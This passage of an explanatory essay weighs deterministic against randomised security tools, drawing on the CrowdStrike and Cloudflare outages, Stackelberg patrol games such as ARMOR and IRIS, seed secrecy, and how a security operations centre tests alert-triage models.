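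A SOC can look for this weakness by rerunning stored alerts with harmless edits, such as renaming a laptop or reordering events that happened in the same second. If the verdict changes, the alert is close to a threshold or the model is relying on something irrelevant. The test takes much less work when the system is deterministic, because any change in the verdict must come from the edit.

Determinism also helps attackers. An attacker with a copy of the product can alter a malicious program until it passes, and if the product is deterministic, the altered program will also pass in a customer's network as long as the other inputs match. If the product's decisions vary from run to run, one success in the attacker's lab is weaker evidence that the program will pass elsewhere.

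Making a security check random doesn't always make it secure. Fujiyama and Shamim found that an attacker's ability to forge a check depended on whether it read data the attacker controlled, not on whether it was deterministic.

### One file and 8.5 million computers

Organisations run identical copies of security software on thousands of computers, so the copies can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 laptops each run a detector that misses 1% of attacks, and an intruder attacks all of them in the same way. If the misses were independent, about ten detectors would miss the attack and the other 990 would raise the alarm. Identical deterministic detectors that receive identical input will either all catch the attack or all miss it. The average number of misses is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that none of them raises the alarm.

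The best-known shared failure of a security product happened on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks on each customer's computer. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor small data files of detection rules without changing the program itself.

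CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the code that applied it, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The rule type was meant to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The mismatch did no harm for months because the 21st field always held a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company released four rules of this type in March and April, and that all worked as expected.

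One of two new rules released in July had a specific criterion in the 21st field instead of a wildcard. The program that checks rules before release let it through because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on one of these channels, the sensor read past the end of a list of 20 values to get the 21st and crashed the computer.

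CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached Windows computers that were online and running sensor version 7.11 or later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Determinism helped spread the fault, because every copy of the program had the same miscount and tried to read the same missing value when it received the file. Random draws in the detection logic wouldn't have supplied that value. However, the fault became a worldwide outage because CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once. It released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution applied to the data files.

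The crash also depended on an input that nobody had chosen. The sensor read whatever was in memory after the 20th value and treated it as an address, checking only that it wasn't zero. CrowdStrike notes that the details of crash records vary with the state of the machine. Computers with the same software and file therefore weren't guaranteed to behave identically, even though millions of them crashed.

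That similarity made the fault easier to diagnose, because a crash record from one computer could explain the failures of the others. A single record identified CrowdStrike's driver and showed it reading the 21st item in a list that held 20 valid addresses. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) describes the same pattern in crash reports from around the world and adds that customers with such a record can repeat the analysis using free tools. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors that had been online before the update were online again.

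Repeating CrowdStrike's tests would never have revealed the fault. The company had run a fixed set of 12 automated test cases on the new type of rule, and every one had a wildcard in the 21st field. Finding the fault required a test with something other than a wildcard in that field.

### Trying an update on a few computers first

CrowdStrike now releases its rule files in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. David Weston of Microsoft told SecurityWeek that such safe deployment practices are "the best tool we have in the toolbox for stopping outages".

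Staged release works especially well for faults that repeat. If a file crashes every computer that loads it, a trial on 1,000 computers will reveal the problem almost immediately. If it crashes one computer in 10,000 at random, the trial has only about a 10% chance of including a crash (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A repeatable fault can stop every computer at once, but for the same reason it is easy to catch on a few computers first, provided that they resemble the rest.

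An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, shows how much harder a fault is to diagnose when it comes and goes. According to Cloudflare (2025), its bot-detection model reads a file listing the traits to look for in each request. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of the file. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. It failed because the new file contained more than 200.

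A query regenerated this file every five minutes. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. The first errors appeared at 11:28, but the team wasn't confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37.

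Cloudflare's software failed on the bad files and worked on the good ones, and nothing in the company's account suggests that it behaved at random. An engineer who reran a failed request with the current file might have seen it succeed and concluded that the fault was intermittent. As with the laptop alert, a rerun is informative only if it uses the original input.

Cloudflare was also moving customers between two versions of its software, and the versions failed in different ways. The newer one returned an error page. The older one kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away ordinary visitors. Running two versions only replaced part of an obvious outage with wrong scores that produced no errors, which may well be harder to notice.

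### What an attacker gains from a predictable defender

A defender who makes no mistakes can still lose if the attacker can predict where she will look.

Suppose a defender can watch only one of two servers at a time. The first is worth 3 and the second is worth 2. If the attacker chooses the server she is watching, she stops him and loses nothing. If he chooses the other, she loses its value. He knows her rule for choosing which server to watch, but not the result of any random draw she makes.

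If she always watches the first server, he attacks the second and she loses 2. If instead she watches the first with probability *p*, an attack on it costs her 3(1 − *p*) on average and an attack on the second costs her 2*p*. The attacker picks whichever is larger:

| Share of the time she watches the first server | Average loss if he attacks the first | Average loss if he attacks the second | Loss after his best choice |
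|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

She does best by making both targets equally attractive, which happens when 3(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, or *p* = 0.6. Her average loss is then 1.2, compared with 2 under the best fixed choice.

A fixed schedule with the same proportions doesn't work, because the benefit comes from the attacker not knowing which server she will watch next. If she watches the first server for three days and then the second for two, he waits until the first is unwatched and takes 3. She would have done better to watch the first server all the time.

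This is a small example of a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues use such games to plan real patrols, because criminals and terrorists can watch the police before they act. They write that in these games "a deterministic policy is a liability for the defender".

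They also warn against protecting targets in proportion to their value. That rule happens to give the right answer in the two-server game, where the servers are worth 3 and 2. If a third server worth 1 is added, the rule protects the three with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The attacker then chooses the first server, and the defender loses 1.5 on average. If the defender leaves the third server unprotected and keeps the 60/40 split between the other two, the average loss stays at 1.2, because the attacker expects to gain more from either of them than the certain 1 from the third.

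The researchers built this reasoning into two programs that security forces have used. ARMOR helps police at Los Angeles International Airport decide when and where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which of its eight terminals bomb-sniffing dogs should patrol. IRIS helps the Federal Air Marshal Service assign undercover officers to flights.

Both programs start with the available officers or units, the targets, and what each side would gain or lose from an attack on each target. They calculate the best probabilities and then use them to draw one schedule at random. Users can override parts of the schedule, though ARMOR alerts them if their restrictions make a checkpoint too unlikely somewhere. Ordóñez and colleagues prefer software for the draw because people easily fall into patterns when they try to act randomly.

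These deployments show that organisations with serious responsibilities will accept a randomised schedule, but they don't by themselves show how many attacks it prevented, which is hard to measure when attacks are so rare. The calculation also depends on the values experts assign to the targets. If the second server is actually worth 4, the defender's 60/40 split gives her an average loss of 2.4 when the attacker chooses it.

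A security operations centre (SOC) can't spot-check every closed alert or examine every server closely. It makes sense to choose which ones to check at random, because an attacker gains from knowing the choices. It makes much less sense to randomise the verdict once the evidence is in. If the evidence shows that a program is stealing passwords, a random chance of closing the alert only helps the intruder.

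Random word choice in a language model is no substitute for deliberately randomizing decisions with planned probabilities. A model that closes an alert in 40% of runs does so because of what it learned in training, and nobody chose that rate to make the attacker's options equally unattractive.

### Secret before the draw and open afterwards

The defender in the two-server game can still allow replay if she records her random seed and keeps it secret until afterwards, as with spot checks. She watches the first server whenever the seed produces a number below 0.6, so if it produces 0.31 for Monday and 0.87 for Tuesday, she watches the first server on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The attacker may know the 60% rule and the program that applies it, but he can't predict her choice on either day. An auditor can confirm both choices once she discloses the seed.

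If the seed leaks, random choice can be worse than a fixed rule. An attacker who learns each morning's draw attacks whichever server is unwatched, so the defender loses 2 on 60% of days and 3 on the other 40%, or 2.4 on average. She would have lost only 2 by always watching the first server. An attacker who sees several days of draws in advance does better, because he can wait for a day when the first server is unwatched and take 3. If he learns only the current day's draw, random choice still loses less on average than the fixed rule as long as the chance of a leak is below two in three (1.2 + 1.2 × ⅔ = 2).

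Keeping the seed secret is therefore part of the defence. To prove later that she didn't swap the seed, the defender can publish its fingerprint before the first draw. But if the seed is a four-digit number, the attacker can compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches, so the seed has to be long and come from an unpredictable source. The defender also needs a generator designed for cryptography, because with many ordinary ones, someone who has seen enough of the output can work out the rest.

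Storing the seed is awkward because the log that makes replay possible is an obvious place for an intruder to look for it. The SOC can encrypt the seed or keep it on a separate machine until disclosure. Ordóñez and colleagues say that ARMOR and IRIS run on computers with no network connection. A SOC can't disconnect its monitoring system, but it could draw the schedule on an isolated machine and transfer only one day's choices at a time. Each period also needs a fresh seed that nobody can derive from the previous one, or disclosing last week's seed would reveal this week's draws.

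Keeping the seed secret does not help if the attacker can see the result of the draw. An intruder already inside the network may be able to tell which server has the extra monitoring and attack the other one. The defender then has to hide the monitoring or redraw faster than the intruder can react.

### Finding a repeatable error and proving it fixed

Supporters of strict determinism have a good reply to much of this. They can accept that a deterministic system makes errors, and makes the same errors everywhere, and still prefer it because a repeatable error is easier to find, fix, and confirm as fixed than one that comes and goes.

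A 2026 fault in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, illustrates the finding. The program crashed during scans, and according to SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved*, administrators first suspected existing infections. They then found that they could recreate the crash on other devices just by starting a quick scan, which suggested that the program itself was at fault. Microsoft fixed the fault by updating Defender's malware signatures.

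On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a check that runs whenever they build the sensor and compares the number of fields with the number of values. They used it to confirm that no other type of rule had a similar mismatch on any platform. Within a week, they had also changed the sensor so that it could no longer read past the end of the list. New automated tests put a specific criterion in each field in turn. CrowdStrike says the original scenario is "now incapable of recurring", and it hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

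Determinism saves the most effort when a team checks whether a fix works. If the program is deterministic, one rerun on the original input shows whether that input still causes the error. If a system makes an error at random in one run out of a hundred, a single clean run after the repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked. The team needs about 300 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is now below 1% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), and even then the error may not be gone.

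A rerun tests only the input that failed. CrowdStrike could go further because its engineers understood the cause, a mismatch between two numbers, and could search for it everywhere else. A learned model has no such number to check. If a SOC retrains a deterministic model that closed an alert from a real attack, a rerun can show that the model now escalates that alert, but not that it will escalate the next attack of the same kind.

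People also have to notice an error before they can fix it. A crash of 8.5 million computers is obvious, but Gemma's 100 wrong verdicts caused no crash and no disagreement between runs. The researchers found them only because they already knew that the logs contained an attack. A real SOC doesn't know whether there was an attack behind the alerts it closes. An intruder who has found such an error can rely on it every time until the SOC tests the model on logs that it knows contain an attack.
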